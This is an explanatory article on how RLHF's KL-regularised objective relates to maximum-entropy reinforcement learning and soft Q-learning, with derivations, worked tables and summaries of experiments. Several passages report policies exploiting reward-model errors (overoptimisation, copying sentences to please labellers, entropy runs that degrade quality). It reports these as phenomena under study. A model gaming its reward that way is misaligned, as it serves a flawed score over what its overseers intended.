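# RLHF as a soft Q-learning problem: how the KL-regularised objective relates to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

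## What do RLHF and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning each try to maximise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare texts from the model, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its texts score higher, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is an older framework, with roots in control theory and the prediction of human behaviour, in which a program receives reward for what it does plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. That bonus is equivalent to a penalty for departing from uniformly random choice, so the two methods maximise the same quantity, except that RLHF penalises departure from the starting language model instead.

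### The language model and the reward model

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y|x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})$$

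In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is already a policy before anyone trains it on a reward.

RLHF usually comes third in training, after generative pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*). Pretraining produces a model that continues documents, and supervised fine-tuning on example responses then trains it to answer prompts. For RLHF, engineers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train a second copy.

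The reward for that training has to come from people, and people are bad at giving absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that labellers could not make consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for a number, so they asked for the best of four continuations instead. Later work mostly uses pairs: *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a dataset in which each entry holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the one the human chose. A reward model $R(x,y)$, typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, turns those choices into scores. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

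$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

If one summary scores 1.5 and another 0.5, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning the comparison. If the gap were 3 points, the chance would be 95%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Ziegler and colleagues used a four-way version, which is the same formula with four terms in the denominator.

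Using probabilities rather than a strict ranking makes sense because the data is noisy. On four-way comparisons for two of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The formula also depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 points to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward for that prompt.

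### The KL-regularised objective

With the reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

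$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when the two agree on every response and positive otherwise. In practice it is estimated from samples. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the penalty for that response is $\beta\log 4$, about $1.39\beta$. The coefficient $\beta$, also called the temperature, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. The reward dominates when $\beta$ is small, while a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference.

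The main reason for the KL penalty is that the reward model was trained on a limited range of text. Its scores are informative for responses like those people compared, but much less so for text that neither people nor the reference model would write. If such text can score highly, a policy trained to maximise reward will find it. Ziegler and colleagues studied this with a stand-in reward whose true values they knew, a classifier's log-odds that a passage is a positive review. They expected unconstrained optimisation of this reward to produce incoherent continuations, and they found that letting the policy move further from the reference model increased the reward but made the text less natural.

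Another of their experiments supports this. For summarising Reddit posts, they compared a reward model trained only on samples from the original model with one retrained on fresh human comparisons as the policy changed. Labellers preferred the policy trained with the updated reward model 71% of the time. Retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks, so how quickly a reward model becomes unreliable as the policy changes evidently depends on the task.

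The penalty also helps preserve the variety of the original model's responses. With $\beta=0$, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls this distribution collapse and credits the KL term with preventing it, but remarks that the motivation for the term "is not widely understood". In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers judged only style, so the task relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the reference model. Their paper also briefly mentions that the term acts as an entropy bonus, which is the link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

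The KL penalty can't correct flaws in the labellers' judgements. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent, so a penalty that favours fluent text does little to discourage them.

Training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust $\beta$ by at most 2% per step to hold the divergence at that target.

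### States, values and two families of algorithm

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and arrives in a new state. For text, the state is most naturally everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF normally sets $\gamma=1$. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the return from every position in a response is then $R(x,y)$ when the only reward is the reward model's score at the end.

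Three averages of the return recur throughout the subject:

- The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the policy $\pi$ continues from state $s$.
- The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\pi$ continues from there.
- The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$.

If a half-written answer would score 0.4 on average once finished, and choosing "not" as the next token raises that average to 0.7, then "not" has an advantage of 0.3.

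Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy and reads the policy off them. It relies on the Bellman equation, which ties each optimal Q-value to those one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

A network produces the Q-values, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. Once the difference is zero, the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value.

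Policy-gradient methods skip the equation and adjust the policy directly. They sample actions, estimate each action's advantage, and raise the log-probability of actions with a positive advantage while lowering that of the rest. Wang and colleagues derive the version for RLHF at the level of whole responses: each sampled response pushes on its own log-probability with a weight of

$$R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

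The extra term from differentiating the log-ratio averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy can usefully move in a single update. Brown and colleagues still describe PPO as the canonical algorithm for RLHF.

Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning differ in the data they can use. The policy-gradient formula is an average over what the current policy does, so it needs fresh samples after each update, or a correction for old ones. Learning from the current model's own samples is called on-policy learning. The Bellman equation holds for every state and action, however the agent came to try it, so Q-learning can reuse old experience or use experience from another policy. This is off-policy learning, which in the broad sense includes learning from a fixed dataset, though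 Wang and colleagues class that separately as offline. The division isn't strict, since the algorithm of Brown and colleagues learns Q-values on-policy.

### The maximum-entropy objective

Ordinary Q-learning produces a policy that always makes the same choice in the same state. This is fine for a chess program but a drawback for generating text or music, as Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) found when they fine-tuned a melody-writing network in *Sequence Tutor*. To restore randomness to the deterministic policy, they sampled notes with probabilities proportional to the exponentiated Q-values, but training had not optimised this sampling policy.

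Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning builds the randomness into the objective. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

It is zero when one action has all the probability and about 0.69 for a fair coin. The objective adds it to the reward at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big]$$

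In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) stress that, because the objective sums over steps, the agent must plan to reach states where it will still have several good options, not merely randomise in its current state. They write $\alpha$ for $\beta$. They first tested their method, soft Q-learning, on a point moving on a plane with four equally good goals around it. The policy it trained reached all four goals, while a standard method with a deterministic policy committed to one at random. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze where one of two identical-looking passages was blocked. Every policy trained with soft Q-learning took the open passage, compared with 60% of those trained with the deterministic method.

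In the mathematics, one operation changes. Where the Bellman equation takes the maximum over next actions, soft Q-learning takes a log-sum-exp, often called a soft maximum:

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

The soft Bellman equation sets each Q-value to the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, and the optimal policy takes each action with probability $\exp((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta)$. Haarnoja and colleagues worked with continuous actions, where the sum in the soft value becomes an integral and sampling from the policy is hard, so they trained a separate network to do the sampling. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its policy can be computed with an ordinary softmax over the Q-values.

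Take a state with two actions whose Q-values are 1 and 0.9.

| β | Probability of the better action | Average Q-value | β × entropy | Soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.973 | 0.058 | 1.031 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.952 | 0.692 | 1.644 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy still favours the better action, and the soft maximum, 1.03, is barely above the ordinary one. At $\beta=1$, the 0.1 gap between the actions has little effect, so the policy chooses them almost equally often, and the bonus for randomness raises the soft maximum to 1.64. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary maximum, and soft Q-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning.

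That bonus can grow as large as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. For the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary this is nearly $11\beta$ per token, on offer for writing gibberish. The KL version avoids the problem by weighting each term by the reference model's probability, as in the soft value that Brown and colleagues use:

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

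If the reference model assigns equal probability to the two actions above, the soft values drop to 0.96 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.95 at $\beta=1$. A weighted soft value never exceeds the largest Q-value, and a large $\beta$ moves it towards the average Q-value under the reference model.

### Where the objectives came from

The soft recursion predates deep reinforcement learning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) infers a reward from behaviour, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis and a model in which a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extends the idea to environments with chance events and gives the soft recursion for Q and V, which becomes classical value iteration if an ordinary maximum replaces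 the log-sum-exp. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops the principle at length. The KL penalty comes separately from control theory. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) sets the cost of control equal to the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled behaviour, which gives the optimal control in closed form once the value function is known. Jaques and colleagues applied KL control to sequence models, with a pretrained melody network in place of the uncontrolled system and rules of music theory as the reward. They observed that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning amounts to KL control with a flat prior. In 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues made soft Q-learning work with deep networks and continuous actions. When Ziegler and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to human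 preferences over text in 2019, they cited Jaques and colleagues for the KL constraint but optimised the objective with PPO instead of Q-learning.

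## Why is RLHF's KL-regularised objective a maximum-entropy problem?

The KL penalty is the average of a difference between two logarithms. Separating them turns the RLHF objective, for a given prompt $x$, into

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|x))$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy of the policy. The other logarithm, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, depends only on the response and the frozen reference model, so it can be treated as part of the reward. RLHF is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the reward $R+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the response-level, or bandit, formulation, in which the prompt is the context and the whole response is a single action, so the entropy is over complete responses.

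As an example, take a model that can write only four responses, with $\beta=0.5$:

| Response | Reference probability | $R$ | $R+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 0 | −0.458 | 0.085 |
| AB | 0.40 | 1 | 0.542 | 0.628 |
| BA | 0.18 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.283 |
| BB | 0.02 | 0 | −1.956 | 0.004 |

The reward model gives AB and BA the same score, but AB's modified reward is 0.4 points higher because the reference model generates AB more often. BB, which the reference model hardly ever generates, has a much lower modified reward than AA.

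*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same split for robot control. If the original policy was itself the maximum-entropy optimum for some unknown reward, with the same temperature, then $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can replace that reward, and fine-tuning optimises the sum of the old reward and the new one. For whole responses this assumption always holds, since any distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The paper also allows separate coefficients, $\omega$ on $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ on the entropy, which makes the optimum proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\omega/\beta}\exp(R/\beta)$. Setting $\omega=\beta$ gives RLHF, and setting $\omega=0$ removes the reference model.

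### The Gibbs policy and the variational identity

The last column of the table comes from an exact solution. Write the reward as $\beta\log\exp(R/\beta)$ and collect everything under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one. They add up to the normalising constant

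$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$$

Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the Gibbs policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Replacing each denominator by $Z\pi^*$ then gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive for every other distribution, so the Gibbs policy is the only optimum. Its score is $\beta\log Z$, the soft value of the prompt. This divergence is measured from $\pi^*$, not from the reference model as in the RLHF objective.

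Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, call the identity remarkable and say they had not found it in the literature on soft reinforcement learning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already derived it up to the constant in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Fan (2026) sets out the other usual proof in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. It maximises the objective with a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one, then uses strict concavity to show that the solution is unique. Both proofs give the same policy, but the identity also shows exactly how much lower the objective is under any other policy.

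In the example, $Z=0.42+0.58\,e^2\approx4.706$. Expected reward rises from 0.58 under the reference model to about 0.911 under the Gibbs policy, whose KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.273 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The Gibbs policy therefore scores $0.911-0.5\times0.273\approx0.774$ on the objective, which equals $\beta\log Z$. The reference model scores 0.58. A policy that always writes AB gets the full reward of 1 but has a KL penalty of $0.5\log 2.5\approx0.458$, so it scores 0.542, which is lower than the reference model's score.

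The proof needs $\beta>0$ and a finite $Z$. Fan ensures that $Z$ is finite by assuming that rewards have an upper bound. The policy must also give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice responses that are unlikely under the reference model incur a large KL penalty but remain possible.

The optimal policy is unique as a distribution over responses. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same distribution, and perhaps none produces $\pi^*$ exactly. If none does, the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. As Fan notes, PPO and related methods optimise approximations to this objective.

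Human comparisons determine the rewards of responses to a prompt only up to an added constant. Adding a constant to all of these rewards multiplies $Z$ by a factor but leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

### What the temperature does

Changing $\beta$ in the example moves the optimum between two limits.

| $\beta$ | AA | AB | BA | BB | Expected reward | KL from reference | $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
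| → 0 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.310 | 0 | 1 | 0.545 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.628 | 0.283 | 0.004 | 0.911 | 0.273 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.479 | 0.216 | 0.015 | 0.695 | 0.028 | 0.639 |
| → ∞ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

As $\beta$ grows to infinity, the optimal policy approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the policy keeps only the best responses, in the reference model's proportions (here 0.40 to 0.18). Even a very weak penalty is enough to fix these proportions. At exactly $\beta=0$ they are arbitrary, because any division of probability between AB and BA earns a reward of 1.

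### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and $\exp(R/\beta)$ as the likelihood, divided by a normalising constant. Korbak and colleagues make this precise by defining a binary variable for whether a response is "optimal", which is true with probability $\exp(R/\beta)$. Probabilities can't exceed one, so rewards must be zero or less. Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward ensures this without changing the optimum.

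In the example, the rewards become −1, 0, 0 and −1. At $\beta=0.5$, AB and BA always count as optimal, and the other two do with probability $e^{-2}\approx0.135$. If we draw responses from the reference model and discard those that don't count as optimal, about 64% survive, and the survivors follow the Gibbs policy exactly. At $\beta=2$, a wrong response passes this test 61% of the time, so knowing that a response passed gives little information about which one it was. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, and a very weak one as making the model treat the observation as absolute truth.

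Training a network to maximise $J$ is variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior that is too hard to compute. $J$ is $\beta$ times a lower bound on the log-probability that a draw from the reference model is optimal, and the gap between that log-probability and the bound is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$.

Korbak and colleagues find this view useful because it separates choosing a target distribution from choosing how to reach it. A developer who wants a chatbot never to swear can first define the target as the reference model with every response containing a swear word removed, then decide whether to fine-tune or to filter. A bad result may come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one, and each needs a different fix.

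Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, use that freedom to seek the optimal policy without fine-tuning, for agents built on commercial models whose weights they could not change. Their method runs several copies of an agent in parallel and uses a small trained network to estimate how promising each partial run is. It repeatedly drops weak runs and duplicates strong ones. If the soft value estimate is correct, the distribution of surviving runs approaches $\pi^*$ as the number of runs grows. In practice, they trained the network to predict the ordinary average return, which is simpler to learn but introduces some bias. The method beat prompting on three benchmarks (online shopping, science experiments and crafting in a Minecraft-style game). With enough computation at test time, it also beat baselines fine-tuned with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient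 method.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Reward maximisation without the KL term collapses onto a few responses. Generative Distributional Control gets comparable results by minimising the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, which is not equivalent to maximising a reward. They conclude that the good results come from minimising a divergence. This is a good argument against plain reward maximisation, but a weaker one against maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, whose objective already includes an entropy term and which also minimises a divergence from a Gibbs policy.

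They concede that their account gives little help with choosing hyperparameters such as $\beta$. It also does not explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues observed in 2022. The Gibbs policy may provide part of the explanation. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum at temperature $\beta$ has an expected reward $\sigma^2/\beta$ higher than the reference model's and a KL divergence from it of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. But this compares optima at different temperatures, whereas Bai and colleagues followed training runs, which need not pass through Gibbs policies.

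It is also unclear how much the explicit penalty matters in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites evidence that, at the same KL divergence, a run with the penalty achieves a higher learned reward than an unpenalised run stopped early, but no higher true reward.

### Entropy without a reference model

Dropping the reference model from RLHF would save the memory and compute needed for a second language model, and keeping the entropy term would still prevent collapse onto one response. This is equivalent to using a uniform reference, since the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over $N$ responses is $\log N-\mathcal{H}(\pi)$. In the four-response example, the optimal probabilities become 0.06, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.06. Expected reward falls only to 0.88, but BB becomes 14 times as likely as before.

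With real text the change is enormous, because almost all strings of tokens are nonsense. Suppose that a summary has 50 tokens, that the vocabulary holds 50,000, and that as many as 100 of them would make sense at each position. Sensible summaries are then about one in $10^{135}$ of all possible strings. With a uniform prior, they are together more probable than nonsense only if their reward is higher by at least $50\log 500$, or about 311, times $\beta$.

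If the reward gap is 10 points, $\beta$ has to be about 0.03. At that temperature, a summary that scores one point more than another is over $10^{14}$ times as likely, so the policy's outputs vary little except among summaries with nearly equal rewards. A language model used as the reference already gives most nonsense very low probability, so $\beta$ can be set to control the choice among sensible responses.

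Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a bound of the same form. Apart from optimisation error, an entropy bonus can reduce the reward by at most its coefficient times the difference between the logarithm of the number of possible responses and the logarithm of the number of optimal ones. If every sensible summary above is optimal, the bound is $311\beta$. In Shen's test with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when fewer were.

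The problem gets worse as responses get longer. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRE* that if a bonus moves a share $\epsilon$ of the probability onto invalid tokens at each step, and one such token spoils the response, the chance of a valid response of $T$ tokens is $(1-\epsilon)^T$. For $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 90% at 100 tokens and under 2% at 4,096.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO under different length limits, with and without an entropy bonus. The tasks were competition mathematics and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that hits a target. With short limits (512 tokens for mathematics, 32 for Countdown), bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy in mathematics. On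 Countdown at 512 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64.12% without the bonus to almost zero, a drop of 64.1 percentage points.

A workable entropy coefficient may exist, but the range is narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model explode, while 0.001 did not.

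Shen's remedy, like that of Huang and colleagues, rewards entropy only among the tokens that the model already considers plausible. In effect, this replaces the uniform prior over the vocabulary with one over a short list that comes from a language model. Unlike a frozen reference model, the list changes as training changes the model.

### SimPO and entropy-only RLHF

One popular method does omit the reference model and works well. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, trains directly on pairs of responses, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, with no separate reward model. It minimises

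$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives this loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With an entropy bonus and no reference model, the optimum is $\pi^*=\exp(R/\beta)/Z$, so the reward is $R=\beta\log\pi^*+\beta\log Z$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $\beta\log Z$ cancels, and the probability that people prefer $y_w$ over $y_l$ is $\sigma(\beta\log\pi^*(y_w|x)-\beta\log\pi^*(y_l|x))$. Replacing $\beta$ by $\beta/|y|$ and subtracting $\gamma$ gives SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün interpret the length normalisation as a temperature that falls as responses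 get longer.

There is a gap in this argument, because $Z$ cancels only if both responses have the same temperature, and the length enters after the cancellation. The gap turns out to be small. If the temperature is $\beta/|y|$ from the start, maximising the objective gives

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log\pi^*(y|x)+1\big)+\lambda(x)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels, leaving an extra term $\beta/|y_w|-\beta/|y_l|$ that SimPO lacks. For $\beta=2$ and responses of 50 and 100 tokens, the extra term is 0.02. SimPO is thus very nearly a maximum-entropy method, apart from the margin, which the entropy objective doesn't supply.

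Çağatan and Akgün then tested whether the same objective works online, where the model learns from samples it generates during training. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method without a value network. Some runs used the usual KL penalty, while others instead subtracted $(\beta/|y|)\log\pi(y|x)$ from the reward. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the generated summaries against those in the dataset.

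For the 1-billion-parameter model, they tried a range of entropy coefficients at two learning rates. At $10^{-6}$, where the KL penalty works well, every entropy run overoptimised, meaning that it exploited errors in the reward model and quality fell. At $10^{-7}$, the runs that did not overoptimise won about 50–55% of comparisons, against 30–35% for the model before reinforcement learning. But a run with the coefficient set to zero also won about 50%, so the improvement probably came from the low learning rate.

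The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse. No entropy run beat the starting model at $10^{-7}$ or even at $5\times10^{-8}$, whereas training with the KL penalty succeeded at $10^{-6}$ in the same number of steps. Tightening PPO's limit on the size of each update from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001 didn't help.

The entropy bonus rose during training in the runs that went wrong, and fell and then settled in the good ones. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that entropy makes reward hacking worse. The correlation fits that claim, but rising entropy could equally be a result of the policy drifting into strange text. The two researchers also tried penalising entropy, which prevented overoptimisation in the 1-billion-parameter model at $10^{-6}$, but the larger model either stopped learning or overoptimised. Neither rewarding nor penalising entropy was an adequate substitute for the reference model.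 The KL penalty also has to be tuned for each model, and one of their KL runs overoptimised because its coefficient was wrong. The experiments used small models on a single task with an automated judge, so they show only that an entropy term alone can fail badly.

SimPO probably avoids the worst of this because its training pairs are already ordinary text. Its loss never compares a good summary with a random string, so the uniform prior is less likely to do harm. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the margin also helps. In DPO, a related method that keeps the reference model, that model's contribution to each comparison stayed within a narrow range during training, so a fixed margin could approximate it. The margin can't be the whole explanation, since SimPO can match DPO even with $\gamma=0$. Even so, when they trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO on the same summaries, it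 overoptimised at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every margin they tried, and did much better at $2\times10^{-7}$.

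## Does it matter whether the action is a whole response or a single token?

For ordinary text generation, the choice doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it does change how algorithms work. RLOO, which Çağatan and Akgün used, treats a whole response as one action, while PPO estimates a value at every token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) see a contradiction in PPO's practice, because the reward model scores complete responses while the value function and the updates work on single tokens. The objective itself is consistent, since a short proof shows that both views have the same optimum. However, one of the proof's conditions can fail when a model calls tools or talks to people.

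### The token-level process

In the token-level formulation, the state $s$ is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The transition is deterministic. It appends the token to the text, so the next state is the concatenation $sa$. Since the state contains the full text, only one sequence of tokens can lead to it. The possible texts therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the finished responses at the leaves.

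The reward is zero for every token except the last, which earns the reward model's score $R(x,y)$. The KL penalty at each token is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. A length limit ensures that every response ends.

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the best total that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, counting both the final reward and the KL costs still to come. The soft Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best total after token $a$, without the KL cost of $a$ itself. With no discount, the soft Bellman equation is

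$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(sa)$$

where $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended.

### The soft value of a half-written response

The proof starts at the end of a response and works backwards. For the last token, $Q^*(s,a)$ is simply $R(x,y)$. At an earlier state, suppose that the best total after each possible next token is already known. The policy then has to choose probabilities for the next token that maximise

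$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}\Big]$$

This is the response-level problem again, with a token in place of the response and $Q^*$ in place of $R$. Its solution is therefore a Gibbs policy over tokens:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\exp\big((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta\big)$$

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$$

Repeating the step backward to the prompt gives the optimal policy at every state. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) and *PITA* (2025) both use this induction. It assumes that the policy's probabilities can be set separately at each state, which may not be possible for a neural network with shared weights.

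For text, the recursion has an explicit solution. Before the last token, $Q^*(s,a)=V^*(sa)$, and putting this into the formula for the soft value and exponentiating gives

$$\exp(V^*(s)/\beta)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\exp(V^*(sa)/\beta)$$

The exponentiated value of a state is thus the average of the exponentiated values one token later, weighted by the reference model. At the last token, the quantity being averaged is $\exp(R/\beta)$. An average of averages is an average over all the ways of finishing the text, so

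$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(R/\beta)\,\big|\,s\big]$$

At the prompt, this expectation is the normalising constant $Z(x)$, which makes the soft value $\beta\log Z$, as in the response-level calculation.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this formula. The right-hand side depends only on the rewards the reference model would receive if it finished the text itself, so the method doesn't need to solve the recursion. It trains a network to predict the distribution of those rewards, using ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target. Because that distribution doesn't depend on $\beta$, one trained network can be used at many temperatures.

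The four-response example shows what the values look like. The reference model writes A first with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After A, it chooses the two second tokens equally often. After B, it writes A nine times out of ten. AB and BA earn a reward of 1, and AA and BB earn nothing. At $\beta=0.5$,

$$V^*(\text{A})=0.5\log(0.5+0.5e^2)\approx0.717$$

$$V^*(\text{B})=0.5\log(0.1+0.9e^2)\approx0.955$$

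$$V^*(x)=0.5\log\big(0.8e^{2V^*(\text{A})}+0.2e^{2V^*(\text{B})}\big)\approx0.774$$

The optimal probability of starting with A is $0.8\exp((0.717-0.774)/0.5)$, or about 0.713. The optimal policy gives B more probability than the reference policy does, because success is more likely after B, but the penalty keeps A more likely overall.

| $\beta$ | $V^*$ after A | $V^*$ after B | $V^*$ at the prompt | Optimal probability of A |
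|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.955 | 0.774 | 0.713 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.639 | 0.770 |
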